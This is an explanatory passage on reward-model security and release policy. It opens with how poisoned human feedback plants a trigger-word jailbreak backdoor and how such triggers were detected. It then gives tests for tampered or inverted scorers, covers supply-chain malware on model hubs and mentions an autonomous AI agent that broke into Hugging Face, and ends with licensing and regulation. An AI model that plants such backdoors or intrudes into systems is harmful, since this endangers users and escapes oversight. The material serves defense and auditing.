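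In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr describe an attack by a single dishonest annotator, who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and labels the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the prompt contains that word, and a policy trained with it learns to give them.

For a 2024 competition, Rando, Croce and colleagues planted a different trigger in each of five Llama 2 chat models and asked teams to find them (*Competition Report*, 2024). An unaltered reward model scored how safe the answers were. The average scores, summed over the five models, were 12.0 with no trigger, −37.7 with the real triggers and −33.4 with the winning team's guesses. Twelve teams made valid entries, and one of them recovered a trigger exactly.

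The two best entries compared the five models with one another. Each model stores a list of numbers for every token, and the lists for the trigger's tokens had changed unusually much. For four of the models, this let the winning team narrow about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. A person who downloads one reward model rarely has four closely related models to compare it with. Even a comparison with the original model would have missed the main alterations in Puri and Prakash's experiment, because their lighter training method left those lists unchanged.

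Detection has progressed slowly since then. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) tested only whether it could tell the competition's real triggers from strong guesses, because finding the triggers would have required major changes to its search method. *Watch the Weights* (2025) used one of the same models to illustrate how hard it is to spot a trigger from a network's internal activity. Research on attacks has spread to image generators (*The Alignment Illusion*, 2025) and to training that uses automatically checked answers instead of a reward model (*Backdoors in RLVR*, 2026). *SAFER* (2025) argues that most work on poisoned preference data demonstrates the weakness but does little to detect or correct it.

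For someone who downloads only the reward model, triggers may be a smaller worry than a plain inversion. Rando and Tramèr assume that the developer reuses the annotator's prompts during reinforcement learning, and Shi and colleagues put the trigger in the training prompts. If a developer uses their own prompts and the trigger never appears in them or in the policy's answers, the policy has no obvious way to learn it. A plain inversion affects ordinary prompts, though it is also much easier to find.

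### Check the publisher and fix the revision

A familiar name on the hub is weak evidence of who published a model. Unit 42, the security research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that people can re-register an abandoned account name and recreate its old model pages, so software that fetches a model by name gets the new owner's files. It is safest to follow a link from the developer's own paper or website and then check the account's history.

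The next step is to record the commit hash, which identifies the revision. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security faults, has a rule (B615) that flags downloads that give only a branch or version name, because someone can replace the files under that name.

Such replacements do happen. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows program in the model files and later changed the chat template so that the model would print the command to unpack it. This was ordinary malware, with no sign of altered values, and the five repositories are a tiny share of the total. Users who had fixed the revision before the update would not have received the new template.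 A reward model's template is worth checking as carefully as its weights, because it can change the scores.

Some publishers sign their commits with a cryptographic key. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that few publishers sign their models and that hubs share no standard way to verify them.

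### Open the files safely

Older model files often use pickle, a Python format whose files can run code when loaded. Hugging Face scans every file for malware at each commit and lists the code that pickle files import, but warns that this is "not 100% foolproof". The safetensors format prevents malicious code from running this way because it stores only the weights and their descriptions.

A downloaded model folder can contain malicious files even if the weights are safe. In May 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372*, a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described a flaw in the Transformers library that let a malicious configuration file download and run code. The notice describes the flaw as occurring when text-generating models are loaded in the usual way, which would include many generative reward models. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* adds that the flaw bypassed the setting meant to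 block such code, and advises upgrading Transformers to version 5.3.0 or later.

This conflicts with the advice to use an old version of the library to reproduce an old score. A user who needs the old version can run it on a machine that has no network connection and stores no passwords or access keys.

Using a safe file format also doesn't show what the weights do. Puri and Prakash's altered models would pass a malware scan because they contain only numbers.

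### Compare the files with a trusted copy

If the download is supposed to be an unchanged copy, the strongest test is to compute a hash of each file and compare it with the original publisher's. Changing even one weight changes the hash. The hash used for comparison should come from somewhere other than the suspect page, such as a colleague's earlier download.

A hash saved earlier is useful even when a model comes from its official page. An autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered public models, and users who had saved hashes before the break-in could check this for the models they rely on.

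Hashes also differ after harmless changes, such as conversion to another file format. In that case a user can load both copies and compare the weights layer by layer. Comparing only the scalar heads would not be enough, because the head hardly changed in Puri and Prakash's altered models. Scoring the same twenty texts with both copies is quicker. The untouched Llama-based model scored sound advice at about 30 on average and the medical copy scored it at about 0, a gap too large to be rounding error.

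If a publisher describes a model as a new version, the user won't find an identical copy to compare it with. The user can still compare it with its parent, but the weights and scores should differ, so the user has to judge whether the new scores make sense.

### Score harmful answers against sound ones

The simplest test of that is to write pairs with one sound and one harmful answer, score them, and count how often the harmful one wins. Suppose that a user writes ten pairs and raises the alarm if the harmful answer wins at least twice. If a model prefers harmful answers with probability p, and the pairs are independent, the test misses it with probability:

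$$(1-p)^{10} + 10\,p\,(1-p)^{9}$$

The test misses a tampered model when it finds no harmful preferences or exactly one. For the medical model on advice pairs, the chance of a harmful preference (p) is 0.876, so the test would miss the model about once in 16 million attempts. On open-ended questions, p is 0.169. The chance of finding no harmful preferences is then 0.157 and the chance of finding exactly one is 0.319, so the test would miss the same model about 48% of the time.

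Fifty pairs with an alarm at three would be much better. The table shows how often each test would raise the alarm for Puri and Prakash's Llama-based models:

| Model and pairs | Harmful preferences | Alarm at 2 of 10 | Alarm at 3 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, advice | 87.6% | Almost always | Almost always |
| Medical, open-ended | 16.9% | 52% | 99.4% |
| Politeness control, advice | 9.5% | 24% | 87% |
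| Untouched, open-ended | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

As the third row shows, a sensitive test on advice pairs would often flag a harmless copy that has had some narrow extra training. Raising the threshold to five of ten on those pairs would flag the medical model more than 99.9% of the time and the control about 0.1% of the time. A sensible procedure is to investigate any model above the low threshold and reject one above the high threshold unless there is an innocent explanation.

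A downloaded reward model may score harmful answers higher for reasons other than tampering. It may be a cost model, which is supposed to do this, or the tester may have used the wrong template or an unsuitable prompt, like the one that made INF's reward model seem to favour wrongdoing.

The choice of pairs matters more than the exact threshold. Fifty pairs about historical figures would not have exposed the problem with the medical model, so the pairs should cover several subjects, including those the policy will deal with. The harmful answers should be calm, fluent and about as long as the sound ones, because an altered model may still give obvious abuse a low score. New pairs are also better than a public set, since someone could train an altered model to pass a test they had seen. Even with these precautions, the test won't reveal a trigger that the pairs don't contain.

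### Look at the margins

The same scores also give the distribution of reward margins, without further scoring. In the original Llama-based model, the sound answer scored 37.1 points higher on average, with a standard deviation of 13.3. After the medical training, it scored 2.6 points lower on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3. A user who had the original model's figures would notice such a collapse immediately.

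But the politeness control's average margin fell almost as far, to 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.3, and the control still ranked 90.5% of the advice pairs correctly. Small margins may therefore mean only that someone has trained the model further on a narrow dataset. They may also just reflect the model's original scale, since public reward models use very different scales. Large margins don't rule out tampering either, because multiplying the scalar head by 12 would make every margin 12 times larger without changing the order of any pair.

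Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation removes the scale. This gives 2.8 for the untouched model, 1.3 for the control, −1.2 for the medical model and −1.7 for the financial one. The negative values indicate inverted preferences, which the pair test already detects. Margin size is most useful for checking a claim that nobody has retrained the model. If a page describes the files as a plain copy or a lower-precision version, but the margins are a twelfth of the original's, the description is wrong and the user should get the files from the original publisher.

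## Choosing licence, access and legal terms for a release

People can compare a download with the original only if the publisher has made the original available. Publishers can ask people to register first, keep the weights on a server that returns only scores, or release some parts and hold back others. A developer can open a closed model later but can't close one that people have already downloaded, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

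### What each kind of access allows

| Release | Re-scoring | Retraining from the data | Inspecting internals | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full download | Yes | If the data comes with it | Yes | No |
| Download after registration | Approved users | Approved users, if the data comes with it | Approved users | Only for people who have no copy yet |
| Scoring through an interface | While the service runs | No | No | Yes |
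| Data without weights | No | Yes | Only in retrained models | No |
| Weights without the harm scorer | Helpfulness only | If the data comes with it | Helpfulness model only | No, but the harm scorer can follow later |
| Public training model and hidden test model | Public model; hidden one on request | If the data comes with it | Public model only | Hidden model only |

Letting people download the full weights supports the most research but leaves the publisher with the least control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can recall every copy or ensure that every copy is fixed. This matters because old reward models, such as Skywork's from 2024, stay popular. If an auditor found a serious bias in one, a corrected version would reach only the users who chose to switch.

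Registration keeps out people who won't identify themselves and gives the publisher a list of users to warn about faults. But every approved user has a complete copy, and any of them could upload it elsewhere. Suppose that each has one chance in a thousand of doing so, independently of the others. With 50 approved researchers, the chance of a leak is about 5%. With 1,000, it is:

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

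Registration can restrict access if the group of registered users is small and the publisher checks who is in it. A form that approves everyone automatically does little more than collect contact details.

An interface lets the publisher log requests, limit them or switch the service off. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, by CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University, found that most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internals needed the weights, whereas researchers can test inputs and outputs on closed models too. For a reward model, an interface would still allow benchmark tests and audits that compare whole sentences, but it would rule out gradient searches and make an exhaustive token search impractical.

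Hosting a reward model and returning only its scores gives limited protection against misuse. Best-of-N selection needs only scores, and anyone who collects enough of them can train an imitation, as Gao and colleagues did with their proxies. A publisher can slow this down by limiting requests or rounding the scores, but both measures also make auditing harder.

Withdrawing a model can also disrupt research. On 12 June 2026, an American export order required Anthropic to stop serving its language model Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to a Mozilla report summarised in @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差 Mozillaレポートが明かす「オープンモデル」の現在地* (2026). An experiment that relies on a hosted reward model could become impossible to repeat if access were cut off in the same way.

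Publishing only the preference data lets others retrain the reward model and search for overlap with test sets, but they can't check the scores the publisher reported. A misuser would have to pay for a training run, but this is fairly cheap, and reversing the labels is as easy as reversing a reward model's score. Data about harm may even be riskier to publish than the reward model trained on it, because it contains the harmful answers.

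Withholding the harm scorer would have worked badly for PKU-Alignment's Beaver. Researchers as well as misusers would have lost the cost model, which scores harm, and the remaining helpfulness model may favour detailed answers to dangerous requests. If one network produces several ratings, deleting the harm output achieves even less, because the internal state behind that rating remains and a modest number of labelled examples might be enough to train a replacement. Withholding makes more sense if the harm scorer contains rare expertise.

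The forum proposal to publish one reward model and hide another does nothing to stop misuse of the public one. The publisher has to pay for a second training run and operate a scoring service. It also has to limit submissions to that service, because people could otherwise tune their text against the hidden model too.

A publisher who is unsure can release in stages. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first had selected security partners test its language model GLM-5.3, then widened access, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging can also become an excuse for delay. The research firm RedMonk found that the wait between a model's announcement and the release of its weights had grown, and that the reasons had shifted from safety checks to commercial ones, as reported in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Publishers who delay should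 say in advance which test results would lead them to release the weights.

### Terms that come with the base model and the data

Publishers can choose a licence only for what they have added. INF's reward model, for example, builds on work by Meta, Skywork, OpenAI and ArmoRM's developer, and INF can't waive any conditions they attached to it.

The base model's licence probably matters most, since a reward model contains a modified copy of the base model's weights. Terms can differ within a model family, so a model card needs to identify the exact base model, not just the family. For example, @IT reports that Alibaba released a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

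It is less clear whether a licence on preference pairs binds a model trained on them. If the labels come from a commercial chatbot, its terms of service may also restrict what customers do with them. Developers who object to distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, have complained that it breaks their terms of service rather than that it infringes copyright.

The terms of reward models themselves also vary. NVIDIA's card for *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward* allows commercial use and modified versions, whereas PKU-Alignment's card for the Beaver cost model lists a non-commercial licence and has no clause about misuse. The non-commercial condition may do more to prevent good uses than bad ones. A company that wants to make its paid chatbot less harmful can't use the cost model without separate permission, but a hobbyist who trains a harmful chatbot and gives it away doesn't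 break the condition.

### What a licence can enforce

Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers model weights, according to @IT. If it does, anyone who copies the files outside the licence's terms may be infringing copyright. If it doesn't, the licence may work only as a contract, which is hard to enforce against someone who got the files from a third party and never agreed to its terms. The Linux Foundation has backed OpenMDW-1.1, a licence designed for models rather than source code, and applied for the Open Source Initiative's approval in August 2026. IBM and NVIDIA already use it for some models.

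Breaches are also unusually hard to detect with reward models. A company can train a chatbot against a reward model and then delete the reward model, whereas a company that sells a chatbot built on someone else's language model has to keep running that model, which leaves something to examine. Developers can hide a fingerprint in the weights to trace copies, although Tse and colleagues warn that such signals are harder to sustain in open models. A policy trained against the reward model would not contain the fingerprint, because it contains none of the reward model's weights. For the same reason, publishers who want their terms to cover such policies should say so in the licence.

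Licence restrictions on use mainly deter organisations with lawyers and a reputation to protect. They can still be worth including, because most companies avoid clear breaches and a written restriction gives a model hub a reason to remove an openly harmful version.

### Hugging Face's rules and its new owner

ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to online platforms' terms, reads Hugging Face's terms of service as allowing the hub to remove any content at its sole discretion and without notice. Users who disagree with a decision can send a complaint, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. ConductAtlas also describes a formal process for copyright complaints, in which the hub may disable a model after a valid notice and the uploader can contest it with a counter-notice. Hugging Face publishes the takedown notices it receives.

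Under a 2024 version of its guidelines, Hugging Face can respond to a model that users flag as high risk without removing it. It can make the model less visible, ask the owner to make it private, or gate it so that people must request access. Several of the policy's strictest rules concern pro-terror content and sexual material involving minors. A scalar reward model can't generate either, but uploaders must also reduce risks beforehand if their files could help to generate such material. That duty might apply to a reward model trained to favour extremist text.

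Enforcement has been patchy. Casper (2025) counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately tuned to lack safeguards (*Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*). The news site Transformer found tools for making sexual images of celebrities that the content policy forbids (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the number of models makes it hard to identify and remove the ones that break the rules. These cases involve models whose names or descriptions reveal their purpose, and an altered reward model with an ordinary name would be much harder to notice.

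Taking a model down doesn't remove the copies people have already made. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the model hub Civitai announced a ban on models of real people, users organised to save them and uploaded them again to Hugging Face. A publisher who announces a withdrawal in advance may prompt people to make copies.

Deleting a reward model can make it harder to check published results that cite a particular revision. Unit 42 also showed that strangers can re-register abandoned account names, so it is safer to keep the account and leave a page explaining the withdrawal. If the fault isn't dangerous, the publisher can add a corrected revision and leave the old one available with a warning.

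NVIDIA confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the deal is expected to close in the first half of 2027, so the announcement did not transfer control of the hub. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the hub will keep hosting open models from every developer and will not require users to have NVIDIA's processors. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026), competition authorities in the United States and Europe are expected to examine the deal.

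The deal would let NVIDIA, which publishes reward models, remove its competitors' models or make them less visible. Huang's promise suggests that NVIDIA has no plan to do this, but the promise gives weaker protection than a rule would. Publishers can protect themselves cheaply by keeping a second copy of their models on their own site, along with the file hashes.

### How the EU AI Act treats a network that returns a number

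The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models", including those outside the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines explains that offering a model for download can count as placing it on the EU market. According to the *EU AI Fact Sheet* from Callaghan Innovation, New Zealand's innovation agency, models for research are excluded only until they are released on that market.

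The Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model has two parts. Training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications), and the model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common estimate of the computation is:

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

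PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a matching example from the guidelines, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 7.5 × 10²² operations. By the same formula, an 8-billion-parameter network reaches the threshold after about 2.1 trillion tokens, and a 340-billion-parameter network after about 49 billion tokens. Many reward models probably start from a base model above the threshold.

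A scalar reward model doesn't meet the second part, because it only returns a number. Although it can judge text on every subject and is useful for filtering, selection and training, all of these uses rely on one task, scoring. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the guidelines exclude models limited to narrow tasks such as transcribing speech, even if they meet the indicative test. An ordinary scalar reward model is therefore probably not a general-purpose model, but the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions and aren't legally binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation.

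Generative reward models are harder to classify. They write text, which Freshfields describes as a strong sign of generality, but some can do little except compare two answers. The GRM models are also difficult to classify because their developer tried to preserve the base model's ability to write.

Someone who makes a reward model from somebody else's model may not count as a provider, even if the reward model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model become providers only if the modification uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the guidelines contain fallback thresholds for people who can't estimate how much computation the original training used.

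Reward model training is usually far below a third. Suppose that a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter network on 26 million pairs, as Skywork did, and that each response and its prompt together contain 1,000 tokens. One pass over the data takes:

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.2 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{21}\ \text{operations}$$

If the base model had used exactly 10²³ operations, a third would be 3.3 × 10²², about 13 times as much. A generative judge with 32 billion parameters would reach that figure after training on roughly 170 billion tokens.

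| Reward model | Can it generate text? | Probable position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar, made from another developer's base model | No | Not a general-purpose model; the modification is also small |
| Scalar, with the ability to write preserved | Perhaps | Unclear, but the modification is small |
| Generative, made from another developer's base model | Yes | Possibly general-purpose, but its maker is probably not a provider |
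| Generative, from the developer of the base model | Yes | The developer may already have duties for the base model |

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

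To qualify, the licence has to allow access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation, and the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. A non-commercial licence like PKU-Alignment's would probably fail because it restricts use, and a licence with a strict clause against misuse might fail for the same reason. Offering an interface without public weights clearly fails. A developer who chooses these options to reduce misuse could therefore have more paperwork than one who releases everything.

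The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has it. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, but models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Preference data taken from people's conversations could also raise questions under other EU laws, such as those on privacy.

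### Rules in the United States

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to disclose how they govern AI and reduce its risks, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The term "frontier developer" hardly fits a university group that trains an 8-billion-parameter scorer, but it could fit a large company that publishes a reward model alongside its most capable language model. The main risks of such a release would come from the language model. In June 2026, Zhang found that governments had mostly required disclosure about serious misuse risks and had not prescribed particular technical measures.

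Rules about a model's country of origin could affect reward models more directly. In late July 2026, the White House accused Chinese companies of improper distillation and suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. A letter opposing restrictions on open models gained 235 corporate signatories within about a week, according to @IT. Several public reward models, including one of NVIDIA's, are built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the effect of a ban would depend on whether it covered models that others had built from Chinese weights. An American developer can reduce this risk by training a second, non-Chinese base model on the same preference pairs.

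Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* proposes including open models in the federal review of AI risks. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes letting leading laboratories cooperate on security without breaking competition law, provided they publish capable open models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Neither proposal is mainly about reward models, but a broad definition of "open-weight model" could include them.

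### Which tests to run before release

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (RAND, 2026), Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers should test open models differently from closed ones, and propose four practices for doing so. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. This is strong evidence that such evaluation is rare, but it doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous.

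A reward model needs different tests from a chatbot because it has no refusals to remove and can't carry out a harmful request. The table adapts the separate recommendations in Tse and colleagues' framework:

| Test for an open language model | Version for a reward model | Is it worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, then measure its dangerous abilities | Reverse the score, train a policy against it and measure the policy | For specialised scorers; expensive for ordinary ones |
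| Let auditors examine the weights and internal states | Search the vocabulary and score paired answers | Yes, and outsiders can do it after a full release |
| Compare the model with tools that people already have | Compare the scorer with a general language model acting as a judge | Yes, because this measures the marginal risk |
| Repeat the tests after an important change | Score a fixed set of sound and harmful answers with each new version | Yes, it takes minutes |

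Testing whether safeguards survive tampering makes the least sense for a reward model, because no training method can stop people from reversing its score. Most of the testing budget should go to comparing the reward model with existing tools. If a prompted language model ranks the same answers equally well, withholding the reward model would do very little to prevent misuse.

### Lighter or stricter treatment

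One reason to treat ordinary reward models more lightly is that their abilities are limited. Tse and colleagues intend their framework for general-purpose models near the frontier in areas such as biology and computer security, and they recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below that frontier. Most public reward models come from small teams and companies that could easily decide not to publish if each release required an outside audit. That would hinder research that depends on downloadable weights, including the kind of audits that found low scores for some groups of people.

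Supporters of stricter treatment can point out that a release is permanent while the tools around it keep improving. Tse and colleagues add that small risks can accumulate across many releases that each looked acceptable at the time. As Zhang reports, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

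The argument about accumulation is weak for ordinary chat scorers, because someone who already has ten of them gains almost nothing from an eleventh. The argument is stronger for the first public scorer in a field where labels are scarce, which could give misusers something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. What a reward model has learned to judge therefore seems a better basis for release decisions than its size or benchmark rank.

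Tse and colleagues sort releases into three zones, which suit reward models reasonably well. A scorer trained on general chat, mathematics and coding belongs in the green zone and can be released in full with good documentation. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion scorer would fit the yellow zone, at least until someone shows that a good prompt makes it unnecessary. Its owner could give approved researchers a limited number of requests through an interface. A scorer trained on experts' judgements of which proposals for chemical weapons would work belongs in the red zone. Its developer should not release the scorer or its training data in any form, because others could use the data to rebuild the scorer.
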